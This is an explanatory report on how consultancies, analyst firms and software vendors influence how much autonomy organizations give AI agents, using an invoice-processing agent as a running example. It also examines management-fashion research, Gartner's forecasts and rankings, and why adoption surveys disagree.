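# How management consultancies and vendor narratives shape the way organizations deploy autonomous AI

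## Consultancies, analyst firms, vendors and the AI agents they recommend

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. Organizations use agents to process invoices, resolve customer complaints and rewrite old software, and each must decide how much an agent may do without a person's approval. Most get outside help with this decision. They hire consultancies, which advise on strategy, operations or technology for a fee; subscribe to analyst firms, which sell research on technology markets; and buy from vendors, which sell the software or the AI model itself. These firms supply much of the vocabulary, numbers and ready-made rules that clients use to decide, and some of them earn more when clients deploy more.

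The relationship predates AI agents, and there is a longer record of what followed in three earlier episodes: enterprise resource planning (ERP), offshoring and robotic process automation (RPA). ERP software handles a company's finance, purchasing, staff and production in a single package. Offshoring moves work, such as bookkeeping or customer support, to countries with lower wages. RPA software repeats rule-based clicks and keystrokes in other programs.

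### What an agent does with an invoice

Suppose a supplier emails a manufacturer a PDF invoice for twelve pumps. The agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, and matches the invoice against the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record. The warehouse recorded only ten pumps, so the agent asks the supplier about the difference. Once the supplier sends a corrected invoice, the agent pays it and records the payment in the ledger.

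After each step, the agent observes the result and chooses the next step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents from fixed workflows by this cycle of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome. An RPA robot follows a script and may fail when a supplier moves the total to another corner of the page. By contrast, according to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the invoice agent in the company's Business Central ERP software reads the captions and tooltips on each screen and works out its next action from them.

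The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts without human intervention. An agent with low autonomy pauses often for approval, while one with high autonomy decides and executes on its own. An autonomy level is a step on the scale between them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes autonomy from capability by holding a model's abilities and the user's request constant and varying only the user's role, which yields five levels. An error-prone invoice agent that can make payments without approval therefore has more autonomy than an accurate one that needs approval.

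The same pump invoice looks like this under three arrangements:

| | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pumps missing | Agent drafts a query; a clerk sends it | Agent sends the query; a clerk can follow the exchange | Agent sends the query and settles the difference |
| Payment | No money moves until a clerk approves | Agent pays; a supervisor monitors and can intervene | Agent pays |
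| How an error comes to light | The clerk spots it in the draft | The supervisor spots it in the log or an alert | The supplier complains, or an auditor finds it later |

Microsoft's Payables Agent is close to the first column. According to the *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it creates drafts and never posts an invoice without explicit human approval, and an administrator can switch it off at any time. It also covers less of the job than the example does, since the overview lists purchase order matching among the features it lacks. The finance software company Ramp sells what the second column describes. *Agentic payments explained* (2026) describes a person who sets policies, monitors outcomes and steps in on exceptions while the agent handles routine payments, though it says most business spending still works with a human in the loop.

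The third column appears more often in sales language than in product descriptions. SAP, the largest European ERP vendor, offers on its *Invoicing Assistant* product page to "eliminate or minimize human intervention" in invoice processing, yet the same page lists routing invoices for approval among the assistant's tasks. Ramp itself advises against making every payment fully autonomous. In its example, a $200 monthly software fee clears immediately, while a $50,000 payment to a new vendor waits for a person to review it. One agent can therefore run at several autonomy levels, depending on the payment.

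"Human in the loop" specifies where a person sits in the process but not what the person does there. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, gives the example of a benefits office where the AI system checks the documents and drafts a decision, and an employee validates and signs it. The signature is a useful check only if the employee can judge the draft. An employee who signs without reading it is still in the loop but provides no oversight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reserves the word "meaningful" for human involvement that improves the decisions. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the EDPS regards the process as automated in effect.

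### Who sells the advice

Strategy consultancies such as McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain sell projects to chief executives and boards. They are hard to study because they rarely publish client lists. Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *What Does Consulting Do?*, used Belgian value-added tax records from 2002 to 2023 to trace payments from client firms to the ten largest strategy and management consultancies. The median client spent about €245,000 a year, and the median engagement lasted a year at most. They also asked 37 current and former consultants what prompts clients to call. Of these, 59% named a redesign of the organization and 41% named cost reduction, and a consultancy can propose AI agents for either purpose.

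The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit company accounts and sell tax and consulting services. They deal with the client's finance department, where the invoice agent would be used. PwC also runs part of some clients' operations, an arrangement called managed services. In *How Solution Providers Are Putting AI Agents To Work* (Millward, 2026), its alliances chief, Patrick Pugh, described rapid growth in managed services that use agents.

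Systems integrators install, configure and connect software for clients. Accenture, one of the largest, is also a consultancy. S&P Global (2026) put its consulting revenue at $9.3 billion out of $18.7 billion in a single quarter, with managed services as its other core business. *Accenture CEO* (Fairfield, 2026) reports that more than 400 clients began their first advanced AI work with Accenture in its 2026 fiscal year. Corsica Technologies, a much smaller Indiana firm with about 200 employees, builds agents for customers that lack the staff to do it themselves.

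Analyst firms sell research subscriptions, conferences and conversations with their experts. Gartner's *2025 Annual Report* lists revenue of $6.5 billion, including $5.1 billion from research and advice, $645 million from conferences and $552 million from consulting. Gartner advised more than 13,000 enterprises that year and held over 200,000 client conversations about AI. It helps buyers choose AI tools and also helps technology vendors price and position them. Its report for 2024 puts vendors' share of its contract value at a little under one quarter.

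Software vendors such as Microsoft, SAP and Ramp advise customers through marketing pages, technical documentation and the settings they ship. They may also charge by use. Microsoft, for example, bills the Payables Agent's AI interactions in credits, so heavier use can cost the customer more. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell models to these vendors and directly to organizations, and since 2026 labs have set up their own service companies to install the models.

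The same firm may advise a client, build its agents and operate them. McKinsey's AI arm, QuantumBlack, builds agents, and McKinsey's *Seizing the agentic AI advantage*, which urges chief executives to move past experiments, uses QuantumBlack's projects as its evidence. This is a reason to treat the evidence carefully but not to dismiss it, because an integrator that has installed twenty invoice agents probably knows more about where they fail than a firm that only writes about them.

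### One decision, from board presentation to live system

If the pump-buying manufacturer's chief financial officer proposes an invoice agent to the board, outside advice enters the decision at six points, beginning with the *label*. The slides call the system an agent, a word with no settled meaning. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* distinguishes AI agents from "agentic AI", which it defines as several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision. On a scale by Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), "agent" is the top level, fully autonomous AI, but most products called agents fall short of it. Microsoft calls its Payables Agent autonomous even though people must approve its drafts. A board that votes for "an autonomous agent" could be voting for a drafting tool or for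 a system that spends money.

The officer may cite a consultancy's forecast without ever having read its report, because vendors pass the numbers on. Ramp's guide to agentic payments repeats a McKinsey prediction of up to $5 trillion in agentic commerce sales by 2030. It also cites a Gartner survey in which 74% of procurement leaders said their data wasn't ready for AI. The board can't tell from a market total whether an agent would pay this manufacturer's suppliers correctly, and on a slide the figure mostly adds urgency. The survey figure is more useful because it at least gives someone a reason to check the supplier records.

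The project team then needs an *autonomy scale* to discuss how much autonomy to give the agent. *Defining AI Agents* sorts such scales by whether they measure how well the agent performs tasks, what role the agent plays, or what role the user plays. An agent that almost never misreads an invoice could score high on task performance but low on a scale of user roles, because a clerk still approves everything. Vendors also present moving up the scale as the usual course. Ramp tells customers that most teams start with existing automation features and expand to more autonomous capabilities over time, at a pace that depends on their data and their regulators.

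A *control framework* sets out which permissions, logs and approvals the agent needs. McKinsey proposes an "agentic AI mesh", a technical architecture for governing both purchased and custom-built agents, and lists uncontrolled autonomy and poor traceability among the risks. Ramp suggests that a person review payments above a set amount, payments to unverified vendors and unusual patterns. The manufacturer could also use the government guidance for enterprises deploying agents that Singapore published in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a ministry announcement, presented the guidance as the first of its kind. Computer Weekly reported that the agency behind it warned of unauthorised or erroneous actions by agents that can, for example, process payments.

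The *business case* for agents promises larger gains as they become more autonomous. In McKinsey's hypothetical call center, generative AI tools that assist the staff improve productivity and resolution times by 5 to 10%, while agents added to the existing workflow save 20 to 40% of the time. If the company rebuilds the process around agents that act on their own, they could resolve up to 80% of common incidents and cut the time to resolution by 60 to 90%. This last design is also the furthest from anything McKinsey measured. Its three client cases are more modest. A bank's early adopter teams cut time and effort on software modernization by more than half. For the other two, McKinsey reports "potential" gains, one from a proof of concept and one from a system not yet in production. McKinsey also writes that simple task automation is enough for standard, repetitive work such as payroll and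 travel expense approvals. Much of an invoice desk's work fits that description, so a finance officer could cite the same report to support a much smaller project.

*Configuration* comes last and is usually done by an administrator or an integrator, long after the board's involvement has ended. Ramp explains on its support pages that AI features in its bill-payment product are turned on automatically for customers, within the limits of their plan. The company supplies a default policy for reviewing bills, which customers can edit. A separate setting controls whether bills are created automatically, and even when it is on, every bill still goes through the customer's own approvers. Microsoft's Payables Agent blocks each supplier record it creates until a person unblocks it. According to the agent's overview, Microsoft also intends to make certain steps in the invoice process optional eventually,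 depending on configuration. Whoever changes such a setting later can move the agent to another autonomy level without a new presentation to the board.

### Three claims about influence

Arguments about advisers often fail to separate three claims: that organizations hear the advice, that it changes their decisions, and that those changes turn out well or badly. If the manufacturer's controller reads a report that recommends automatic payment of small invoices, the company has heard the advice. The advice has changed a decision only if the controller raises the automatic limit from zero to €5,000 and would not have done so otherwise. Whether the higher limit was a good idea depends on late fees, duplicate payments, fraud and the hours it frees.

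There is plenty of evidence that organizations hear from advisers, including Gartner's 200,000 conversations. Bijnens and colleagues also cite earlier research in which chief executives placed consultants among the top three groups of outsiders they spend their working time with. These figures measure only contact, but advisers also claim to influence what clients do. Peter Rodenhauser, the president of Corsica, told Millward that clients rely on service providers to guide adoption, and that providers have a responsibility to keep clients from moving too fast. His account is first-hand, but his business depends on clients relying on providers in this way.

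To show that advice changes decisions, a researcher needs some idea of what the client would have done without it. Bijnens and colleagues set out three views of what consultants do. They may transfer knowledge the client lacked. They may lend outside approval to a decision managers had already made, a possibility that also matters in research on management fashion, the study of why organizations adopt whatever technique looks most advanced. Or they may help managers or owners take a larger share of the firm's income at others' expense. Outside approval makes influence hard to measure. A consultancy's slides can be central to the discussion of a decision they did not change, but they can also help a plan win approval from a board that would have refused it from the finance department alone.

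The Belgian data offer some of the best evidence available on whether consulting in general produces good results. The economists compared firms whose spending on the big consultancies jumped to at least three times its recent average with similar firms without such a jump. Over the next five years, labor productivity at the clients was 3.6% higher on average and wages were about 2.7% higher, with no sign that labor's share of income fell. These results are evidence against the view that consultants mainly help owners take from workers. They are weaker evidence that the advice itself helped, because firms choose when to hire consultants, and the economists acknowledge that this choice may explain some of the difference. The records also end in 2023 and cover consulting projects of every kind, so they cannot show whether advice about AI agents has the same effect. The study's outcomes cover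 only client firms and their workers, which leaves out effects on others, such as a supplier whose payment is delayed because an agent misread an invoice.

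## Why organizations follow technology fashions and what they gain from it

The pump manufacturer's board has to vote on an invoice agent before anyone can show how the agent will handle the company's suppliers and records. Boards that bought ERP systems in the 1990s were in much the same position. Social scientists have three main accounts of how organizations choose when they can't yet judge for themselves. All three give outsiders a large part in the decision, but they differ on whether the buyer is copying others, trying to look up to date, or trying to understand something new.

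### Copying, fashion and the organizing vision

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field, such as hospitals or banks, become more alike even when this doesn't make them more efficient. They described three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from bodies an organization depends on, such as a government or a dominant customer. Normative pressure comes from professions whose members learn the same methods and move between the same employers. Mimetic pressure leads an organization to copy others when it doesn't know what works. DiMaggio and Powell predicted that the less an organization understands how its methods produce results, the more closely it will model itself on organizations it considers successful. They also thought consulting firms spread a few standard models, because large organizations tend to choose from the same small group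 of firms.

On this account, the manufacturer's finance chief looks at what the best-regarded competitor has bought. The theory predicts that organizations will resemble each other, but not necessarily that they will give AI more autonomy. If auditors and large customers all insist that a clerk approve payments, the same pressures will spread human review.

Copying other organizations can be an inexpensive way to find a workable solution when nobody understands the problem well, according to an older argument that Staw and Epstein (2000) recall in *What Bandwagons Bring*. Wang (2009), in *Popular Concepts beyond Organizations*, summarizes a related idea from economics, the informational cascade, in which buyers who see many others adopting a technology discount their own doubts and follow. The earlier adopters' average estimate may come close to the technology's true value if they judged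 independently, but if they were also following others, a hundred adoptions may reflect the judgment of only the first few.

In 1996, the management scholar Eric Abrahamson turned his attention from the buyers of management ideas to their suppliers. He defined a management fashion as a passing collective belief that a technique is at the forefront of rational management, and he called the consultancies, business schools, gurus and business media that spread such beliefs fashion setters. He argued that owners and employees expect managers to use efficient methods and keep improving them. These groups can rarely check whether a method is efficient, so a manager can satisfy them by using methods they already believe to be efficient and new. Fashion setters compete to supply such methods. They try to anticipate what managers will want next, choose or invent a technique, and make the case for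 it in books, in articles and at conferences. Consultancies, like their clients, are under pressure to keep up, because those that arrive late risk looking behind the times. Once a technique is common, using it no longer makes anyone look advanced, and demand shifts to newer ones.

Abrahamson's uncertain buyer therefore adopts a technique while it is gaining popularity and may drop it when it goes out of fashion, whether or not it worked. He thought that real economic and technical problems, not only vanity, influence which techniques catch on.

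The information systems researchers E. Burton Swanson and Neil Ramiller proposed in 1997 that a new technology spreads along with an organizing vision, a shared public idea "for organizing in a way that embeds and utilizes information technology". Vendors, consultants, journalists, analysts and adopters all contribute to it and nobody owns it. Wang gives the example of Siebel Systems, which once dominated the market for customer relationship management software but never controlled what people said the idea meant. The vision helps buyers understand what the technology is for, gives them a reason for adopting it that others will accept, and attracts the money and skilled people needed to make it work. An uncertain buyer is more likely to act when the vision is clear and fits a problem the buyer already has.

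The vision can also diverge from the product. Wang found that ERP's popularity rose with press coverage of the business problems it was later expected to solve, but not with coverage of the problem it was originally designed to solve. The effect largely disappeared once ERP had passed its peak. If AI agents follow the same pattern, a year of headlines about labor shortages could make them more popular even if their capabilities stayed the same. Popularity matters because managers receive more information than they can attend to. Ramiller described an "airline magazine syndrome", in which a chief executive reads about a technology on a flight and returns demanding immediate action from the head of information systems.

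The accounts differ most on what happens to a technique after the attention fades. Abrahamson's implies that many buyers will abandon it. DiMaggio and Powell's suggests that organizations will keep it, because by then an organization without it looks odd. In Swanson and Ramiller's, much depends on whether adopters' experience matches the vision.

### Reputation, pay and performance

In *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (2010), Ping Wang also tested directly what companies gain from following a technology fashion. The study covered 109 large companies from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003. All had appeared on Fortune's list of most admired companies and had reported their budgets for eight technologies that were fashionable at some point, including ERP, e-commerce, data warehouses and knowledge management. Wang counted how often each company's name appeared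 in articles that also mentioned a technology then gaining popularity, and could then compare these counts and the budgets with the company's later results.

| | More press mentions alongside a fashionable technology | More investment in fashionable technology |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation, following year | 0.52% higher for each 1% rise in mentions | 0.66 points higher per $1 million, on a scale of 1 to 10 |
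| Chief executive's salary and bonus, following year | About 0.27% higher for each 1% rise in mentions | About $45,000 higher per $1 million |
| Company performance | No better or worse | Lower in the following year, higher by the third |

The reputation gain from press mentions appeared even at companies that had not invested in the technology. Companies that engaged with a technology after its peak saw no reputation gain, which would be expected under a fashion account but not under a pure efficiency account. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because if the figure of 0.66 points were a constant rate, $14 million would lift a company from the bottom of the scale to the top.

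The timing matters for anyone deciding on an AI agent because the chief executive got a raise within a year, regardless of company performance, while the company benefited in the third year, after an initial loss. An executive who changed jobs after two years would have received the raise and left before it was clear whether the system helped the company.

Most of the eight technologies Wang studied became part of ordinary work after the publicity ended, and Wang concludes that large companies can get real value from fashionable technologies. This may not apply to every such technology, because companies chose how much to invest, and those with good prospects may have spent more and improved for other reasons. The companies were also large enough to absorb a bad first year.

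With management techniques, better reputations and higher pay came without a later gain in financial performance. Staw and Epstein counted the articles linking each of 100 of the largest US industrial corporations to quality programs, teams or employee empowerment. Because a company can talk about a program without running one, they also used another research team's interviews to identify the 36 companies that had made a serious effort at total quality management (TQM), a company-wide program for improving quality. Neither the publicity nor the TQM programs predicted any change in financial performance over periods of three to five years.

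Companies with TQM programs did gain in reputation. In Fortune's 1995 ratings, where the average was 6.67, they scored about 0.35 points higher than companies with similar size, performance and earlier reputation. Publicity and running a program each added to reputation separately, so the raters were not responding to publicity alone. The gains appeared in ratings of innovativeness and management quality, but not in ratings of financial soundness or use of assets, which raters can check against the accounts.

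Chief executives' salaries and bonuses also rose, but their long-term pay, which boards more often tie to results, did not. Staw and Epstein could not tell whether executives pursued these rewards or simply received them. They also warned that a corporation's profit is an indirect measure of a quality program's effects, and that plant-level data, such as defects or downtime, might have shown better results for the techniques.

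### When consultants bring something that works

A randomized trial in India collected this kind of plant-level data. The trial is the best evidence for the opposing view, that consultants bring firms methods that work and that the firms would not have developed on their own.

J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, from a research center that specializes in randomized trials, describes how researchers in 2008 randomly divided 17 textile firms around Mumbai, with 28 plants between them, into a treatment group and a comparison group. An international consulting firm, working at no charge to the textile firms, first spent about 15 days in every plant, measured its performance and recommended changes. It then spent about 15 days a month for four months at the plants of the 11 treatment firms, helping managers introduce 38 practices. These were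 basic methods already standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as keeping the floor tidy, recording defects by type and reviewing the records every day.

Quality defects at the plants in the treatment group fell by roughly half, and output rose by 9.4%. Productivity rose by 16.6% within the first year, and the researchers estimated the extra profit at around $325,000 per plant per year. In *Does Management Matter?*, the academic report of the trial, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues concluded that the firms had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Managers had not heard of some practices and doubted that others would be profitable. J-PAL calls the evidence on this point speculative, but it fits better with the view that consultants spread knowledge than with the view that they mainly sell appearances.

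*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports on the plants nine years after the experiment. The treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices the consultants introduced but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that managers left and that directors lacked time. Many practices had spread to other plants within the same firm, but few had spread between firms, even though the firms were in one industry and one region.

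The Belgian study by Bijnens and colleagues covers ordinary paying clients in a rich country. Its main comparison follows 296 firms that began a major consulting project and spent an average of about €600,000 extra in the first year, or 3% of the wage bill. The economists compared each group of clients with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of firms that never hired the consultancies and whose earlier results had moved in parallel with the clients'. The average gain in labor productivity was 3.6%, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large. The gain grew over time and was larger at firms that started out less productive, as one would expect if consultants help laggards catch up. Output relative to all inputs, including capital and purchased services, did not clearly improve.

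The economists asked the consultants in their survey and 70 academics what consulting does. The answers suggest that useful advice and outside approval often come in the same project. Among the consultants, 79% agreed that consulting improves productivity and helps firms grow, and 52% agreed that it mainly helps managers carry out tough decisions by lending them legitimacy. Among the academics, 51% agreed with the first statement and 64% with the second. One practitioner wrote that clients use consultants to reach agreed conclusions faster and "sell them more convincingly to stakeholders". The remark fits Abrahamson's argument, but good plans also need a board's approval.

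### How far this evidence reaches AI agents

The Indian consultants taught methods that factories elsewhere had used for decades. Some advice about invoice agents is similarly well established. A consultant who gets a finance department to clean up its supplier records, write down who may approve what, and count errors every week will probably help it, with or without an agent. Advice on how much money an agent may spend without approval has no comparable history, and the products keep changing. The trial also removed the commercial side of consulting, since the clients paid no fee and the practices did not require them to buy a particular vendor's software.

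The Belgian results exclude the Big Four accounting firms because the economists could not separate those firms' strategy work from their audit and tax services. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about companies that hire Deloitte or PwC to install agents.

None of this research measured how much companies let a technology do unsupervised. Wang's budgets record only what they spent on it. If the findings on reputation hold for agents, a company has a reason to be seen using them, and an announcement would probably be enough. The manufacturer might tell the trade press about its "autonomous" invoice agent while a clerk still approves every payment. Fashion would then explain the purchase and the press release, but not the agent's level of autonomy. Fashion could also affect autonomy directly, since an executive who wants to look more advanced than competitors that also have agents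 might push for fewer approvals. The theories allow for both, and only data on what organizations permit their agents to do could show which happens.

The third-year gains that Wang found are also hard to apply to AI agents. They came from technologies that companies kept long enough to learn, whereas the model inside an agent may change several times in three years. After a change, some of what the staff learned would still be useful, such as which suppliers send unreliable invoices, but their sense of which errors the agent tends to make might be out of date.

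### Asking a language model for strategy advice

A manager who distrusts consultants can now ask a chatbot the same question for much less money. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reported on a study of such advice led by Esade Business School in Barcelona. The researchers presented seven language models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, with workplace dilemmas across 15,000 simulations. Each dilemma offered two options, such as pursuing long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to automate or augment employees' jobs.

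The seven models usually clustered around the same option across different situations, although advice that took the circumstances into account should have varied. The researchers called this result "trendslop". The preference often remained when they reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of one.

The researchers trace the pattern to training text, in which words such as "augmentation" have positive associations and "commoditization" has negative ones. In *Mean Articulation Machines*, McBride (2026) makes the related argument that language models are sensitive to how often things occur in their training data. Consultancies and vendors publish a great deal about AI agents. If their reports are well represented in that data, a manager who asks a chatbot to check a consultant's proposal may get the consultants' opinion back in different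 words.

The bias doesn't necessarily favor more autonomy. "Augmentation" implies keeping employees involved, so a model with this preference might recommend that the manufacturer use an agent that drafts payments for a clerk. A later model, trained on a few years of articles praising unattended finance departments, might recommend more autonomy. The popular answer is also sometimes right, and human consultants given the same dilemmas might have agreed with one another just as often. The simulations measured what the models recommended, not whether managers act on such recommendations. The researchers still considered models useful for generating alternatives and finding blind spots. A finance chief following that advice would ask the chatbot for the strongest objections to the invoice agent and leave the choice to people who know the suppliers.

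## How forecasts, surveys and rankings of AI agents are made

Published numbers look more solid than a chatbot's opinion, and the manufacturer's finance chief can collect several in an hour. On a slide they look equally certain, even when they rest on different kinds of evidence. In one survey, about 35% of organizations already used agentic AI. Analysts predict, based on their own judgment, that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. The claim that about 95% of AI pilots bring no return comes from a small study whose text gives that figure several meanings.

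### How an analyst firm earns its money

Gartner's research clients pay in advance, and more than three quarters of their contracts run for several years. According to Gartner's annual report for 2025, the research business has a contribution margin of 77%, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service. Supplying an existing report to one more subscriber costs little, and profits depend heavily on renewals. The number of client enterprises fell from 15,200 in 2022 to 13,300 in 2025, although total contract value rose.

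Gartner tries to keep clients by writing about what they ask. Its software analyzes their searches, their consultations and the questions they type into Gartner's chatbot, and analysts write about the most urgent topics. The firm now has more than 6,000 documents on AI. This helps a subscriber with a question about invoice agents, but it also amplifies fashions. When headlines lead clients to search for agents, Gartner publishes more about agents, which gives journalists more to report. Gartner can see in its search logs what managers will want next, which Abrahamson's fashion setters had to guess.

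Vendors also subscribe to Gartner, which rates their products for other clients. This conflict of interest has limits, because the other clients together pay Gartner more than three times as much as vendors do and would have less reason to renew if they thought vendors could buy good ratings.

*How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, a 2016 book by the sociologists Pollock and Williams, put the whole industry-analyst business at $6 billion and several hundred firms. Gartner's revenue alone has since passed that total. A reviewer of the book on a London School of Economics blog recalled helping to manage IT projects at another university, where people kept mentioning what "Gartner" had suggested and the reviewer thought for a while that Gartner was a colleague.

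### How a vendor gets its place in the Magic Quadrant

Gartner's best-known ranking, the Magic Quadrant, is a square chart of the vendors in one market. The horizontal axis shows "completeness of vision" and the vertical axis shows "ability to execute". Vendors that score well on both appear at the top right and are called leaders. The other three quadrants hold challengers, visionaries and niche players.

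*The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool*, by Pollock and Williams, describes how Gartner compiles its Magic Quadrant. A vendor that wants to be included starts by answering a questionnaire. The marketing director of one highly ranked vendor said the response ran to about 50 pages and covered everything from product strategy to individual features. Gartner's analysts also speak to customers the vendor recommends, to clients whose names Gartner keeps confidential, and to one another. The analysts then score the vendor from 1 to 3 on each criterion, and colleagues review the result before publication. A vendor's position on the chart therefore reflects both checkable facts and opinions whose sources readers can't see.

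The sociologists followed one market for a year. They attended industry conferences, interviewed vendors and read hundreds of emails belonging to an IT manager they call Sergio. His organization was installing a customer management system from a vendor they call SoftCo. Gartner's analyst for the market, "Bob", doubted SoftCo's ability to execute and was watching three of its installations, including Sergio's.

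Sergio wanted SoftCo to keep investing in the product, so he built a relationship with Bob and made sure SoftCo knew that Bob was watching. SoftCo responded by assigning better staff to the project. When the launch date approached and the software wasn't ready, Sergio at first resisted a delay because it would confirm Gartner's doubts. After a short postponement, the system went live with many unresolved faults, and the organization had to shut it down within days. Sergio wrote to Bob that the project was going "really well" and that he had delayed the launch to allow thorough testing.

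Bob was hard to persuade. Another customer had told him that its SoftCo project was £2 million over budget before implementation had begun. He also knew that SoftCo had 20 to 25 people working on a product that competitors staffed with 50 to 150. In the next chart, SoftCo moved up slightly but did not overtake anyone.

Pollock and Williams conclude that the ranking contains real knowledge and also changes the market it describes. Sergio's organization got better service because of the ranking, then took a risk it would probably have avoided otherwise. Buyers joked about the chart's flaws but still used it. One IT director, who had until recently led a SoftCo user group, complained that Gartner's analyst had never called. This evidence comes from one market in the 2000s, and Gartner has since published more about its methods. But a company that serves as a vendor's showcase for agents might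 be similarly tempted to let an invoice agent pay suppliers unattended before testing it properly.

Gartner analysts Flewelling, Weaver and Black advise clients to use the company's Magic Quadrants to narrow down their choices but not to base a decision on them alone.

### Taking the June 2025 forecast apart

In a press release of June 25, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The only measurement in the release is Gartner's January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees. Of these, 19% said their organization had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42% said it had invested conservatively, 8% said it had not invested, and 31% were waiting or unsure.

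The poll measured interest among people who attend Gartner webinars. Several may have worked for the same organization, and each decided for themselves what "significant" meant. The results don't cover canceled projects, so they can't support the forecast, although a reader who sees the two close together might assume they do.

The 40% figure is a judgment by analysts who talk to many companies, and it may be a good one. Gartner doesn't give a calculation in the release or define "project" or "cancellation". A two-week trial that a finance department ends because the agent misreads invoices might count the same as a failed three-year program, though the trial would be money well spent. The forecast's deadline is still a year away, and Gartner doesn't compare the figure with the cancellation rate for ordinary software projects.

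Some of the reasoning is already out of date. Anushree Verma, the Gartner analyst quoted in the release, said that current models lacked the maturity to achieve complex business goals on their own or follow nuanced instructions over time. She was describing the models of mid-2025, and agents have since become far more capable. Cost, unclear value and weak controls are separate problems that better models don't automatically solve.

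In the same release, Gartner predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. This forecast is even harder to check because nobody counts day-to-day work decisions. Paying an invoice could be one decision or several, depending on whether steps such as matching the order and choosing the payment date count separately.

Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were "real". It accused many of the others of agent washing, or rebranding assistants, chatbots or RPA as agents without substantial agentic abilities. The release doesn't list the 130 vendors or describe the criteria Gartner used to identify them. The proportion is also uncertain because "thousands" is imprecise. If there were 2,000 vendors, 130 would be 6.5% of them, compared with 2.6% if there were 5,000.

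The warning is still useful because a buyer can test for agent washing without knowing Gartner's criteria. The manufacturer could give a vendor the invoice for twelve pumps and a delivery record for ten, and watch what the software does. An agent investigates the difference and chooses a next step. A rebranded RPA robot stops or follows a rule someone wrote for this case. A rebranded chatbot explains what a clerk should do. If an ordinary rule handles the problem reliably, the manufacturer may not need an agent, and Verma made the same point about many products sold as agents.

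### Testing the August forecast

Two months later, on August 26, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Further down, Gartner writes "up to 40%", which would be correct for any result from zero to 40%.

The August forecast is also difficult to reconcile with Gartner's June prediction that 33% of enterprise software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. The August figure is higher and is for a date at least a year earlier, and both releases quote Verma. The categories may differ, since "agentic AI" could mean something more demanding than a task-specific agent. But the August release treats task-specific agents as a stage in the development of agentic AI, and it doesn't mention the June figure.

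With the deadline only weeks away, the available evidence supports the direction of the forecast but can't confirm the percentage. Microsoft has added an invoice-processing agent, the Payables Agent, to its ERP software, and other vendors sell similar features. Calculating the share would require a list of all enterprise applications and a rule for deciding which ones qualify, and Gartner's release provided neither. The release describes assistants as dependent on human input and agents as able to perform complex tasks from end to end. The Payables Agent processes incoming invoices without waiting for a request but can't post one without approval, so two careful people could classify it differently. Agent washing, in which vendors relabel assistants as agents, would inflate the count.

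Gartner addressed the August release to executives at software companies and told them they had three to six months to set their agent strategy or risk falling behind. If enough of them followed the advice, the forecast would have helped cause the outcome it predicted, much as the Magic Quadrant affected SoftCo's behavior. The description of agent washing also changed with the audience. Gartner had presented it in June as something vendors did to buyers, but in August described it as a common "misunderstanding" about what to call an assistant.

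### Why adoption surveys disagree

The origin of the 35% figure is better documented. In *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues (2025) analyzed survey answers collected from 2,102 people in 116 countries in spring 2025. They found that 35% of organizations had adopted agentic AI and another 44% planned to deploy it soon. MIT Sloan Management Review ran the survey with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which sponsored the research and employs three of the five authors.

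What counts as adoption is less clear. The same report's chart of traditional AI counts organizations that are only piloting the technology as users. If the researchers applied this rule to agents, the 35% includes companies with one trial in one department. Some companies may have become adopters without deciding to, because vendors are adding agents to products their customers already use, according to Ransbotham and colleagues. Chevron's chief data officer told them that more than half of the company's workforce has access to AI tools "and, by extension, access to agentic AI", but access is a poor measure of how many employees use an agent.

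In McKinsey's 2025 State of AI survey of 1,993 people in 105 countries, 23% of respondents said their organizations were scaling an agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39% said theirs were experimenting with agents. A vendor could truthfully quote either the 23% or the combined 62%, which includes both stages of adoption.

The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses produced a much lower figure, even though it covered AI of any kind, not just agents. In 2025 it asked a large sample of employers whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. That summer, just under 10% said yes.

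| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, January 2025 | Webinar attendees | Any investment in agentic AI | 61% |
| Ransbotham and colleagues, spring 2025 | Respondents in 116 countries | Adoption of agentic AI, possibly including pilots | 35% |
| McKinsey, summer 2025 | Respondents in 105 countries | Scaling agents, or experimenting with them | 23% and 39% |
| US Census Bureau, summer 2025 | US employers of all sizes | Any AI used to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | Just under 10% |

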